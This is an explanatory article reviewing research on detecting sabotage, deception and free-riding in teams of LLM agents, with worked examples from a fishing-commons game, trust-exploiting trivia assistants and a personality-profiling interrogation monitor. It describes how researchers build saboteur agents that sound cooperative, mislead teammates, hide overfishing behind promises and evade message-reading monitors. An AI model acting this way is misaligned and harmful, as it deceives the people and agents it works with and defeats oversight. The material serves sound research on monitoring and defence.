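# Detecting Sabotage and Free-Riding in Teams of LLM Agents

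## How agent teams work and how one member can fail the rest

An LLM agent is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that works on a task in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes four parts of an agent: the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a decision function that maps the history so far to the next action. An agent team is several LLM agents that exchange messages and work on the same task.

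Developers build teams to split up large jobs, follow several leads at once and have one agent check another's output. Whether a team beats a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim and colleagues measured changes ranging from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70% on sequential planning. A team also depends on its members doing their part, because one agent can spoil a result the others would have got right. An uncooperative agent is a team member whose behaviour harms the group's result, whatever the cause.

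### A team at work

Anthropic has described a team of three Claude agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, that builds web applications. In one run, the user asked in one sentence for a tool to make retro video games, with a level editor and a playable test mode. The planner turned this sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Before each round, the generator and evaluator agreed on a written contract defining "done"; the contract for the third round had 27 criteria. After the generator wrote the code, the evaluator used a browser-control tool to click through the running application as a user would, then graded it. If any grade fell below a set threshold, the round failed and the generator received a list of faults.

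Each agent got its role from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before work starts. The agents communicated by writing files, which other agents read and answered in the same file or a new one. The team produced a working game maker. A single agent given the same request produced one in which the game did not respond to the keyboard, though at less than a twentieth of the cost.

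Each agent builds on what another has written, so mistakes pass from one agent to the next. Anthropic's developer told the planner to avoid technical detail because an error in the specification would carry over into the code.

### Who may send messages to whom

The communication structure of a team determines which agents can write to which others. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, work with the three structures that most of the literature uses:

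- **Centralised:** a coordinator splits up the task, hands the parts to specialists and assembles what comes back.
- **Decentralised:** all agents are peers. Each reads the others' messages and does its own analysis, and the group settles on an answer by discussion or vote.
- **Layered:** agents at a higher level plan and integrate, while agents below them carry out the subtasks.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a fourth, the shared message pool, a common board that agents post to and read from. Papers use these labels differently. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the layered structure as a chain of agents. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, classes a fixed sequence of agents as decentralised because no agent plans for the group. Results for "layered" or "decentralised" teams therefore apply across papers only if the set-ups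 match.

A defender can conveniently monitor a centralised team from its coordinator, but the coordinator is also a single point of failure, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) points out. The team's structure also affects how far one agent's errors spread.

### Saboteurs and free riders

A saboteur is an agent that works against the team's goal, usually while sounding cooperative. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user asks a team to solve a coding problem. One agent presents a related subtask as relevant, the others build on the suggestion, and the team delivers code for the wrong problem. Every message is fluent and fits its sender's role. Another of their saboteurs raises side issues and insists on exhaustive checks until the job takes far more time and computation than it should, which it can do without giving a wrong answer. When two or more agents coordinate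 against the team's goal, it is called collusion.

A free rider takes the benefit of the team's work while contributing too little or taking too much. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) shows why this is tempting, using the example of a team of six people. Five extra hours of work from one member save the team twelve hours in total, but that member's share of the saving is only two hours. A purely self-interested member therefore skips the work, even though the team would gain from it.

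LLM agents don't gain free time by shirking, so experiments on free-riding need to measure something countable instead of effort. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which six players contribute to a pool that has to reach a target. Without being told to free-ride, most of the models contributed less as the number of generous partners (copies of Grok 4.20) rose from one to five. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing once the pool was full, which is hardly a fault, while GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less from the start.

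Taking too much matters most with a common-pool resource, a shared stock that regrows but collapses if overused. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents negotiate over such a stock, such as fish, for up to 12 rounds. Four cooperative agents running on GPT-4.1-mini kept the stock from collapsing for all 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent among the four, it lasted 5.2 rounds on average.

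Psychologists studied both problems in people long before LLM agents existed. Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) studied social loafing, the tendency of individuals to put in less effort as their group grows. Kerr and Bruun (1983) linked free riding to the feeling that one's own effort is dispensable, and Felps, Mitchell and Byington (2006) examined how a single "bad apple" can spread dysfunction through a group. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea of social loafing to language models. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) are more cautious in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*. They argue that the human categories rest on social and cognitive mechanisms that LLM agents do not share, so they borrow only the methods for coding how a group repairs trouble. Theirs seems the safer use of the psychological research.

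### Different causes, same record

Suppose the reviewer in a coding team approves a broken program. An attacker may have compromised the reviewer by altering its system prompt or by planting an instruction in a document or tool it uses. Kavathekar and colleagues test all of these routes. Alternatively, the developer may have written a prompt that never asked for thorough tests, or the model may be a poor reviewer. Anthropic's developer saw the last problem in early runs, when the evaluator found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. The log can look the same in each case, with an approval followed by a program that does not run.

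In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of "Byzantine" agent, using the traditional distributed computing term for a component that may behave arbitrarily. A *faulty* agent follows the team's protocol but gets things wrong, through limited ability or error. An *adversarial* agent departs from the protocol, for instance by sending different messages to different neighbours. Lee and colleagues assume that teammates cannot tell the two apart. The difference shows only over time, since a faulty agent may improve after reading better answers.

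The clearest numbers come from experiments with shared resources. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that teams of four agents running Mistral-7B, a small model, exhausted the stock after one round on average, whether all four agents were cooperative or one was not. (Only the two GPT models showed the perfect stability that the paper's abstract attributes to cooperative agents.) A defender could not have detected the uncooperative agent from the collapse alone, but individual withdrawals would have offered some evidence. The share of excessive withdrawals was 43% in the fully cooperative teams and 80% in the teams with an uncooperative agent. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced this simulation, had already suggested that models overuse the stock because they fail to work out the long-term effects of greedy actions. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025)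 applies the word "rogue" to agents whose outputs show signs of uncertainty, with no ill intent involved.

A team may be able to limit the damage from a failing member without knowing the cause, but someone has to find the cause to repair the team, because a planted document, a bad prompt and a weak model need different fixes.

### Detection, attribution and correction

Detection is noticing that something in the team is wrong, attribution is naming the agent responsible, and correction is changing what the team does to stop or repair the damage. Success at one does not guarantee the next. Heo and colleagues placed four agents in a cooking game in which one of them kept putting ingredients on out-of-the-way tables. A teammate directed a correction at the culprit in 97% of these episodes, but in only 31% of them a single message both did this and described what had gone wrong. The teams recovered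 little.

Attribution is hard partly because a fault often becomes visible far from where it began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates the origin of a failure from its activation, its first visible deviation, its later symptoms and its final form. A monitor (a model or program that examines the team's record and flags suspect agents) can detect trouble at any of these later stages, but to attribute the failure it has to trace it back to its origin.

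It also needs a rule for who counts as responsible, and here the two main benchmarks disagree. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, take a failed run τ and ask what would have happened if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. Write *Z* = 1 for failure and *Z* = 0 for success, and τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ for the repaired run. The mistake is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

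and if several mistakes qualify, the earliest takes the blame. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make an exception where a later agent had the job of catching the mistake. If a coder invents a fact and a verifier lets it through, they hold the verifier responsible. Apply this to a saboteur whose work slips past a careless reviewer: Zhang and colleagues' rule names the saboteur, Chen and colleagues' rule the reviewer. The latter suits a developer who wants a sturdier pipeline, but it is the wrong rule for finding a saboteur.

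Accuracy is modest under either. Zhang and colleagues' best method, using models from early 2025, identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Chen and colleagues reached 65.9% for agents and 30.3% for steps on their own collection of 220 failures. By August 2026, *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had raised step accuracy to 55.2% on one part of Zhang and colleagues' data. All these tests used ordinary failures, in which no agent was trying to hide.

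### Counting hits and false alarms

Take 20 agents, of which 4 are saboteurs. A monitor flags 5 agents and is right about 3 of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cooperative agents | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged agents that are uncooperative, here 3/5 or 60%. *Recall* is the share of uncooperative agents that the monitor flags, 3/4 or 75%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67, and is low whenever either is low. The *false alarm rate* is the share of cooperative agents that the monitor flags, 2/16 or 12.5%.

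Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor works. This monitor is right about 17 of 20 agents, or 85%, but a monitor that never flags anyone would score 80%. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of agents that are uncooperative. The base rate here, one in five, is high for a real system.

### What a defender can see

The amount of evidence available depends on the observer's access. Xie and colleagues assume the observer is a user, who sees the task and the agents' messages but none of the system prompts. Chen and colleagues assume the observer is the developer, who can also log each agent's full input, its tool calls with their results, and the team's configuration. When Chen and colleagues withheld the inputs and configuration from their best log-reading method, its accuracy fell from 66% to 54% in identifying the agent at fault and from 30% to 17% in identifying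 the step.

Six kinds of evidence matter for the defences, and the sections on defences follow this order:

- the messages, which another language model can read;
- the answers an agent gives under questioning;
- teammates' observations of each other's answers and actions;
- actions, costs and results, from which a defender can estimate what each agent contributed;
- the pattern of messages, meaning who writes to whom and how unusual that is;
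- activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals. Activations become important when agents pass internal states to each other instead of text, because a transcript then omits part of the exchange. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) investigates this case.

### How experiments produce a saboteur

Most experiments create the saboteur by giving one agent a hidden instruction. Heo and colleagues run all four players on the same model and append a secret persona to one player's prompt, tuned so that this player misbehaves about 30% of the time. Kavathekar and colleagues add malicious text to one agent's system prompt and leave the others unchanged. Kulshreshtha and colleagues use a more elaborate pipeline that drafts several multi-turn plans for misbehaviour, discards those that break the rules of the simulation,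 and scores the rest on fidelity to the intended behaviour, payoff, persuasiveness and how hard they would be for a defender to detect. The winning plan becomes the agent's persona, which the pipeline revises after every turn. An incompetent agent is easier to create, and Lee and colleagues did so by using a weaker model for two of their seven agents.

When researchers give an agent a hidden instruction to sabotage its team, they know for certain which agent is the saboteur. They need to know this to compute precision or recall, but the resulting rates describe agents that obey an order to misbehave. An agent that free-rides unprompted, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the pool game, may leave different traces.

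## A language model that reads the team's conversation

The simplest monitor is another language model that reads the team's messages and names any agent that seems uncooperative. It needs only a transcript and a prompt, and works regardless of which models the agents use. Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested two such monitors against six uncooperative behaviours. The monitors easily identified agents that made threats or openly grabbed resources, but largely missed agents that made false promises or hoarded out of fear.

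### The fishing game

The tests used GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced. In its fishing version, the agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, and the simulation removes all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish one unit at a time, at random, until none remain. A moderator playing the mayor then announces each agent's catch, and the agents discuss what to do next. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

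The sustainability threshold is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. For a stock *h* and a growth factor *g*, it is

*f* = max{*x* : *g*(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*}.

Since the fish double, *g* = 2 and the threshold is half the stock. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely. *Cooperate or Collapse* used five agents, so each could safely catch 10 tons. Kulshreshtha and colleagues used four agents, so the equal share is 12.5 tons.

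### Six uncooperative behaviours

Kulshreshtha and colleagues took their six behaviours mainly from game theory:

- **Greedy exploitation:** the agent takes more than its fair share, often behind polite language.
- **Strategic deception:** the agent makes cooperative promises that nothing forces it to keep, and plans to break them.
- **Threat:** the agent uses threats to make others give up resources or accept bad terms.
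- **Punishment:** the agent harms others who break rules or compete with it, even at a cost to itself.
- **First-mover advantage:** the agent acts early to set terms that leave the others with only worse options.
- **Panic buying:** the agent overuses the resource early because it fears that others will, and so helps to cause the shortage it feared.

These labels describe motives and tactics more than visible acts. A greedy agent, a deceptive one and a panicking one may all catch 25 tons in the same month and so look the same in a log of catches. The distinction matters for a monitor that reads messages, because each kind of agent talks differently.

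Agents can also threaten to punish sustainable catches. In a sample plan from the paper, the agent warns that it will take 40 tons in every round after anyone exceeds 8 tons. A teammate that catches 10 tons, which is sustainable, would trigger this.

### Building the uncooperative agent

The uncooperative agent's instructions come from the pipeline described earlier, which generates, verifies, scores and refines plans for misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries out all four steps. It starts by writing five plans, each of which sets out for every round what to say, how much to take, and details such as the stock level that sets off a panic. A plan's score is the average of four ratings from 0 to 1,

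*s* = (*f* + *u* + *d* + *p*)/4,

for fidelity to the behaviour (*f*), payoff to the agent (*u*), difficulty of detection (*d*) and persuasiveness (*p*).

Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured the effect of each step on system health, their average of five quantities scaled from 0 to 1: how long the resource lasts, the share of runs in which it lasts all 12 rounds, the agents' gains, the equality of those gains, and the share of withdrawals within the sustainable limit. A single generated plan cut system health to 51.1% of the cooperative level. Adding scoring lowered it to 27.0%, adding verification to 23.0%, and adding refinement to 16.1%. Most of the extra damage therefore came from picking a good plan, and a smaller part from adapting it during play.

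### The damage to the team

The table compares fully cooperative teams with teams that had one uncooperative agent. The second figure in each pair is an average over the six behaviours.

| Model run by the agents | Share of runs lasting 12 rounds | Rounds survived | Excessive withdrawals | System health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.0 → 0.2 | 12.0 → 6.0 | 0% → 17.4% | 100 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 → 0.0 | 12.0 → 5.2 | 0% → 34.4% | 100 → 16.6 |
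| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.8 → 0.0 | 10.0 → 3.5 | 8.3% → 62.9% | 94.3 → 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 → 0.0 | 8.0 → 2.0 | 34.0% → 76.7% | 79.7 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.33 → 0.2 | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24.4% → 31.0% | 72.9 → 32.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 43.0% → 80.0% | 64.0 → 40.0 |

The survival figures are more trustworthy than the composite score. Applying the published formula to the GPT-5-mini row gives a system health of about 55.7, not the reported 23.2. The composite also ranks a sabotaged Mistral-7B team above a sabotaged GPT-5-mini team, although the Mistral-7B team exhausted its lake after one round and the GPT-5-mini team lasted six.

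First-mover and greedy agents destroyed the resource fastest, followed by agents that used threats or panic buying. Deception took longer, and punishment took longest because a punishing agent cooperates until another agent provokes it. The damage extended beyond fishing. A threatening agent cut system health from 100 to 20.0 in the fishery, from 89.9 to 13.3 in the pollution game and from 96.1 to 14.5 on the pasture.

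Only the two GPT models allow a clear comparison, because Llama-3.3-70B teams completed only one run in five even without an uncooperative agent. Small models also failed in *Cooperate or Collapse*, where they never sustained the resource past the first month. Much of this failure seems to come from poor arithmetic. Adding a sentence that gave each agent the harvest level above which the stock would shrink raised survival time by four months on average. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing experiment with three runs per setting and again found that smaller models failed without this sentence.

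This suggests a way to tell a weak agent from a hostile one. If an agent overfishes because it cannot work out the limit, telling it the limit should help. A saboteur would keep overfishing or would need a new excuse. None of these studies used the sentence as a detection test, but it would take little effort to try.

### What a log of catches reveals

Suppose the four agents agree to catch 10 tons each. Three keep to the agreement, but the fourth, whom Kulshreshtha and colleagues call Luke, catches 25 tons after politely agreeing to 10.

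| Round | Stock at start | Three cooperative agents | Luke | Left in the lake | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | ask for 30 | asks for 25 | 0 | collapse |

The lake is empty in the fourth round. Luke ends up with roughly 83 tons and each teammate with about 37. Had all four kept to the agreement for 12 rounds, each would have caught 120 tons, so even Luke does worse than he would have by cooperating. Kulshreshtha and colleagues illustrate the same story with a stock of 85 after the first round and a collapse in the seventh, but those figures do not follow from the doubling rule, which both *Cooperate or Collapse* and Curvo and colleagues state.

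A small excess grows quickly. If the team's total catch exceeds 50 tons by *e* tons every round, then after *n* rounds the stock is

2*e*(2ⁿ − 1)

tons below its starting level of 100, for as long as the fish last. Luke's catch makes *e* = 5, which gives shortfalls of 10, 30 and 70 tons. With an excess of a single ton the shortfalls are 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and the lake is empty in the sixth round. For the first few rounds the stock hardly moves, so a monitor that watches only the stock gets its clearest warning when there is little time left.

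Some free-riding never shows in the stock. If Luke catches 20 tons instead of 25, the total is exactly 50, and the lake refills every month even though Luke takes twice as much as each teammate for the whole game.

A log of individual catches exposes both versions in the first round. Luke agreed to catch 10 tons but caught 25 in one version and 20 in the other. Subtracting the agreed catch from the logged catch reveals the excess, however polite the messages are. Without the log, a defender can sometimes still work out the team's total catch. If the stock was 100 tons and is 90 after doubling, then 45 tons remained and the team caught 55, which is 15 more than the agreed 40. The defender can then detect the overfishing but can't attribute it, since any of the four agents could have taken the extra fish. If 50 tons or more remain, the stock refills to the lake's 100-ton limit, and the defender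 can't work out even the total.

The defender also has to compare each catch with what the agent promised, rather than with the current sustainable share. By round 3 the stock has dropped to 70 tons and an equal sustainable share to 8.75, so the three honest agents, still catching the agreed 10, are over the limit as well. A monitor that used the sustainable share would flag the whole team. This may be why excessive withdrawals exceed 25% in several rows of the earlier table, although Luke makes only a quarter of the withdrawals.

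Under GovSim's standard rules, the mayor announces every catch, so Luke's secret lasts only until the end of the month. Researchers can switch the announcement off to study deception. Even when catches are public, teams do not always correct overfishing. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined a community of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one run, the group persuaded the newcomer to reduce its catch to a sustainable level. In other conversations from the same experiments, agents that had overfished usually avoided the subject.

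### Two monitors for six behaviours

Kulshreshtha and colleagues gave both of their monitors a description of the task and the conversation up to a certain round. The description explains that the resource is limited and that cooperation means respecting agreements about its use, but it gives no figures. Both monitors ran on a model the paper calls GPT-5.1-mini, and both had to answer with one agent's name or "None", without an explanation.

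The first monitor, Doctor Defense, comes from PsySafe, an earlier framework for psychological attacks and defences in agent teams. Its prompt lists 12 warning signs. Some, such as lying and exploiting others, apply well to agents sharing a resource, while others are traits such as seeking admiration or showing no remorse. The second monitor uses the researchers' own prompt, which only asks whether any agent is acting uncooperatively in the current turn.

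The researchers scored a monitor by how often it named Luke, so the score measures attribution. They plotted the rates for each behaviour on a radar chart without printing the values, and only the general pattern is clear:

| Behaviour | How often the monitors named Luke |
|---|---|
| Threat | easily identified |
| Greedy exploitation | easily identified |
| First-mover advantage | plotted, but not discussed in the text |
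| Punishment | plotted, but not discussed in the text |
| Strategic deception | largely undetected |
| Panic buying | largely undetected |

The researchers' own prompt did better than Doctor Defense. They credit its design for shared resources, but the printed prompts don't support this. Both monitors received the same task description, and the researchers' prompt adds nothing about resources but omits Doctor Defense's list of 12 signs. A likelier explanation is that this list led the monitor to focus on an agent's personality instead of whether the agent was keeping its agreements.

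Threats stand out because the threatening agent announces its plan. Its prompt instructs it to declare that it will catch 25 tons every month, and that it will take everything if anyone objects, so a monitor only has to read the message. A deceptive agent writes what a cooperative agent would write, so a monitor has to compare what it promised with what it caught.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not specify whether the transcripts included the mayor's catch reports, and how a developer should respond depends on whether they did. If the reports were there, the monitors missed a simple discrepancy, and the developer could have ordinary code subtract the actual catch from the promised catch and put the result in the prompt. If the reports were missing, the monitors had no catch figures to compare with the promises, and a stronger model would not have helped much.

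Panic buying is also hard to detect because the shortage may be real. The agent cooperates until the stock falls below a level set in its plan, then takes as much as it can. By then its alarm sounds reasonable, and honest agents that keep to an old agreement are also taking more than the sustainable share. Even a monitor that could see every catch would have to judge whether the agent was reacting to the shortage or making it worse.

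Reading for hostility would also miss a saboteur that sounds helpful and merely delays the work.

### Weaknesses in the test

The test of greedy exploitation was easier than it should have been. Kulshreshtha and colleagues define greed as something an agent often hides behind polite language, and their opening example is an agent that promises to take 10 tons and secretly takes more. But in the experiment, they told the agent to be openly selfish and that it need not hide its intentions. The top-ranked sample plan begins with the message "Going all in from the start. Maximum extraction mode."

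This plan nevertheless received 1.0 for detectability, a score meant to reward plans that are hard to detect. The scoring model may have used a high number to mean "easy to detect", as the word suggests. The printed instructions for the scorer neither define the term nor list it among the criteria. If so, the pipeline was favouring conspicuously greedy agents, and the high detection rate for greed applies to agents whose greed is obvious. The result for strategic deception is probably a better guide to the polite overfisher of the opening example.

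A second gap is that Kulshreshtha and colleagues report no results for teams in which all four agents cooperate, so we can't tell how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in such a team. Both prompts allow the answer "None", but otherwise ask for a single name. If there are several problematic agents, the Doctor Defense prompt asks for the worst one, while the researchers' own prompt does not cover that case. A monitor that always accused someone would not be penalized under this scoring, and random guessing would name Luke a quarter of the time. False alarms would be a particular risk in teams of weaker models, because their honest members also overfish.

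The hardest behaviours also may not have occurred in every run. Human raters checked five runs of each behaviour and found it in 29 of the 30 runs, which is the 96.7% accuracy in the paper's abstract. The one failure gives a single behaviour a score of 80%, but that behaviour is panic buying in the paper's text and strategic deception in its table. Monitors missed both behaviours most of the time, and one absent case in five would explain a small part of that. The paper gives no figures for agreement between raters.

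Finally, the scores do not measure how early a monitor identified Luke, and in this game a one-round delay matters a lot. If the team removes Luke after the second round, the stock stands at 70 tons. The other three can keep catching 10 tons each, and the lake is full again two rounds later. If they remove him after the third round, only 30 tons are left, and the same catch empties the lake at once. They would have to notice this and cut their catches to 5 tons or less each, unless the environment already enforced a quota.

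### Judging an assistant by its behaviour

An uncooperative agent may send no messages. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether a language model, called an overseer, could recognise a hostile AI assistant from a team's decisions and the conversation of its human members.

The data came from an earlier experiment reported in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-five teams, each with three university students and one AI assistant, played 25 rounds of trivia. In each round, the students answered on their own, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed the question. Each student then divided "influence points" among the four team members. The team's score was the total points given to members with the correct answer, so the students did best if they learned whom to trust.

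For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was helpful and gave the right answer 75% of the time. For the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. An algorithm trained on how people's trust rises and falls decided when to lie, so the assistant rebuilt trust in some rounds and exploited it in others. When it lied, it backed the wrong answer of the student with the best record so far. If all three students were right, it gave the right answer too.

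The overseer saw the students' chat, everyone's choices, the difficulty of the question and the influence points, but not the question itself. It had to decide whether the assistant was malicious or was trying to help but sometimes made mistakes. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo showed it 10 rounds, 5 rounds or a single round at a time. Half the samples in the 10-round set and in the 5-round set were malicious, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

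| Rounds shown | Overseer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82.0% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81.2% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4.1-mini | 69.4% accuracy |
| 10 | GPT-4o | 51.2% accuracy |
| 5 | o3 | 82.4% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79.4% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, no written reasoning | 50.0% accuracy |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 82.6% accuracy |
| 1 | all models without fine-tuning | recall 0%, false alarm rate 0% |
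| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | recall 100%, false alarm rate 17.8% |

The better models did well with five or more rounds. The main error was failing to detect malicious assistants, because weaker models, and all models given a single round, tended to call the assistant helpful whatever it did. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo call this a benign bias and connect it with sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree too readily with the people they talk to. A simpler explanation for the single-round results is that the prompt warned the overseer that a helpful assistant also makes mistakes, so one wrong answer was weak evidence of malice to a model that did not know how often each kind of assistant was wrong.

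Fine-tuning (further training) on only 50 labelled examples, half of them malicious, removed the bias. These single-round examples came from three teams, and the model was tested on the other 22, which it had not seen in training.

These results are less impressive because the overseer seems to have been given the correct answers. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo write that it could not see them, but the prompt in their appendix lists the correct option among the data for each round. With that information, the overseer needed little insight into intent to spot this assistant. The assistant lied in 260 of its 375 hostile rounds, or 69%, while as a helper it had been wrong only 25% of the time. If errors were independent and occurred at these rates, a program that flagged every 10-round sample with five or more wrong answers would be right about 93% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower,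 because the assistant lied more towards the end of the game. They claim in the abstract that simple rules do not easily identify the behaviour, but they give no score for such a rule.

The fine-tuned model's results look very much like those of a program that flags every wrong answer. Such a program would catch all 260 lies, for a recall of 100%. It would also flag about 62 honest mistakes from the helpful phase, out of 365 rounds without a lie. That is a false alarm rate of 17%, close to the 17.8% that the researchers measured. The model may well have learned only to compare the assistant's answer with the correct one. If so, its success would not carry over to a team whose work nobody can check until later.

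Another part of the study does suggest that the models used more than the answer key. When the researchers withheld the difficulty of the questions and the influence points, o3 got worse while the other models improved, and GPT-4o rose significantly above chance. All of these percentages come from only 50 samples of 10 rounds, so an accuracy of 82% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The much narrower intervals in the paper presumably reflect repeated runs on the same samples.

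For live use, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo had the fine-tuned model judge each round separately and called the assistant malicious once the number of flagged rounds passed a threshold. Accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three. The longer a team works together, the more likely this method is to accuse an honest assistant, because false alarms accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 17.8% per round, and assuming independent rounds, about two out of three honest assistants would collect more than three flags in a 25-round game. Counting only flags from the most recent rounds would prevent this build-up, but it would also ignore older lies by an assistant that has gone back to earning trust.

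## Profiling and questioning individual agents

A monitor that only reads is limited to what an agent chooses to write, but a defender can also question the agent and check whether its answers fit its earlier conduct. AgentXposed, a system built by Xie and colleagues, tracks scores for each agent's apparent personality and interrogates agents whose scores shift. In their tests, it caught between 56% and 78% of saboteurs, depending on what the saboteur did and how the team communicated. Two later studies by other researchers got weaker results from it.

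### Four ways to do harm while sounding helpful

Xie and colleagues designed four concealed behaviours:

- **Suboptimal fixation:** the agent keeps recommending a solution that is defensible but not the best, and argues for it on grounds such as safety or simplicity. In one example, the team loads a program with so much error handling that it runs but becomes hard to maintain.
- **Reframing misalignment:** the agent shifts the team to a related but different problem, as in the earlier coding example.
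- **Fake injection:** the agent presents an invention as common knowledge. It might recommend a software library that does not exist, and the program fails after its teammates adopt the suggestion.
- **Execution delay:** the agent drags out the work with side issues and needless checks.

All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each sabotaged team had one saboteur in a randomly chosen position. For each communication structure, the researchers used 100 questions from each of six datasets. The table gives results for decentralised teams on three of these datasets: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Tokens are the chunks of text that models process and that providers bill for.

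| Saboteur's behaviour | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | HumanEval accuracy | Tokens per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saboteur | 85% | 96% | 84% | 6,502 |
| Suboptimal fixation | 73% | 85% | 74% | 7,664 |
| Reframing misalignment | 79% | 89% | 51% | 7,279 |
| Fake injection | 76% | 67% | 55% | 6,971 |
| Execution delay | 83% | 95% | 77% | 10,941 |

Performance fell most on programming, where a program fails its tests if it solves a slightly different problem or relies on an invented library. On the multiple-choice test, where fixed options leave less room for reframing, fixation did the most damage. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 84% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the small HumanEval drop under delay could be chance, but the drops to 55% and 51% are far too large for that.

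Xie and colleagues describe layered teams as the most robust because a validator at the bottom checks what the other agents produce. This holds for programming, where fake injection cut accuracy only from 76% to 66%, but not for GSM8K, where reframing cut layered teams' accuracy from 94% to 69% while decentralised teams lost only 7 points. The GSM8K results also contradict the paper's statement that accuracy on that benchmark stayed high under every attack.

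In decentralised teams with one reframing saboteur, HumanEval accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, even though the saboteur was a smaller share of the larger team. Accuracy also fell as discussion rounds increased from one to four. The study describes no saboteur-free teams of the same sizes, so some of the decline may come from longer discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents rather than from the saboteur.

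### From a personality profile to an accusation

AgentXposed uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits: Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness. Another language model acts as a judge and infers the traits from what each agent writes, rather than from a questionnaire.

1. **Baseline.** The judge reads the agent's role description and early messages and scores each trait out of ten.
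2. **Monitoring.** As the team works, the judge scores the agent again. AgentXposed computes the average change across the six traits,

   Δ(*t*) = (|*s*₁(*t*) − *s*₁(0)| + … + |*s*₆(*t*) − *s*₆(0)|)/6,

   where *s*ₖ(*t*) is the score for trait *k* after turn *t*. If Δ exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 1, the agent becomes a suspect.
3. **Questioning.** The judge writes questions tailored to the suspect, in the style of the Reid technique, a method of police interrogation. It points out inconsistencies, presents signs of deception and plays down their seriousness to encourage an admission. After each answer it updates the scores and writes the next question. The final accusation rests on the size of Δ.

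If Honesty-Humility falls from 8 to 4, Agreeableness from 7 to 5 and Conscientiousness from 8 to 7, while the other traits stay the same, the average change is 7/6, or about 1.17. The agent then comes under suspicion.

The formula ignores the direction of change, so an agent that starts to seem more honest also moves closer to being accused. It also gives all six traits equal weight, although Xie and colleagues chose HEXACO for its Honesty-Humility trait, which researchers have linked to deceptive and exploitative behaviour in people. If only that trait changed, it would have to move by more than six points out of ten to cross the threshold, but an agent would reach the threshold if the judge shifted all six scores by one point.

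A more serious problem with the baseline is that the saboteurs in these experiments had their hidden instructions from the start. Their early messages were already part of the sabotage, so an agent that misbehaves steadily should show little drift. Part of the measured change may come from the judge's instructions. The judge has to rate personality for the baseline, but for later scores it has to look for deception and lower Honesty-Humility if it finds any. An agent could therefore behave the same way throughout and still get different scores.

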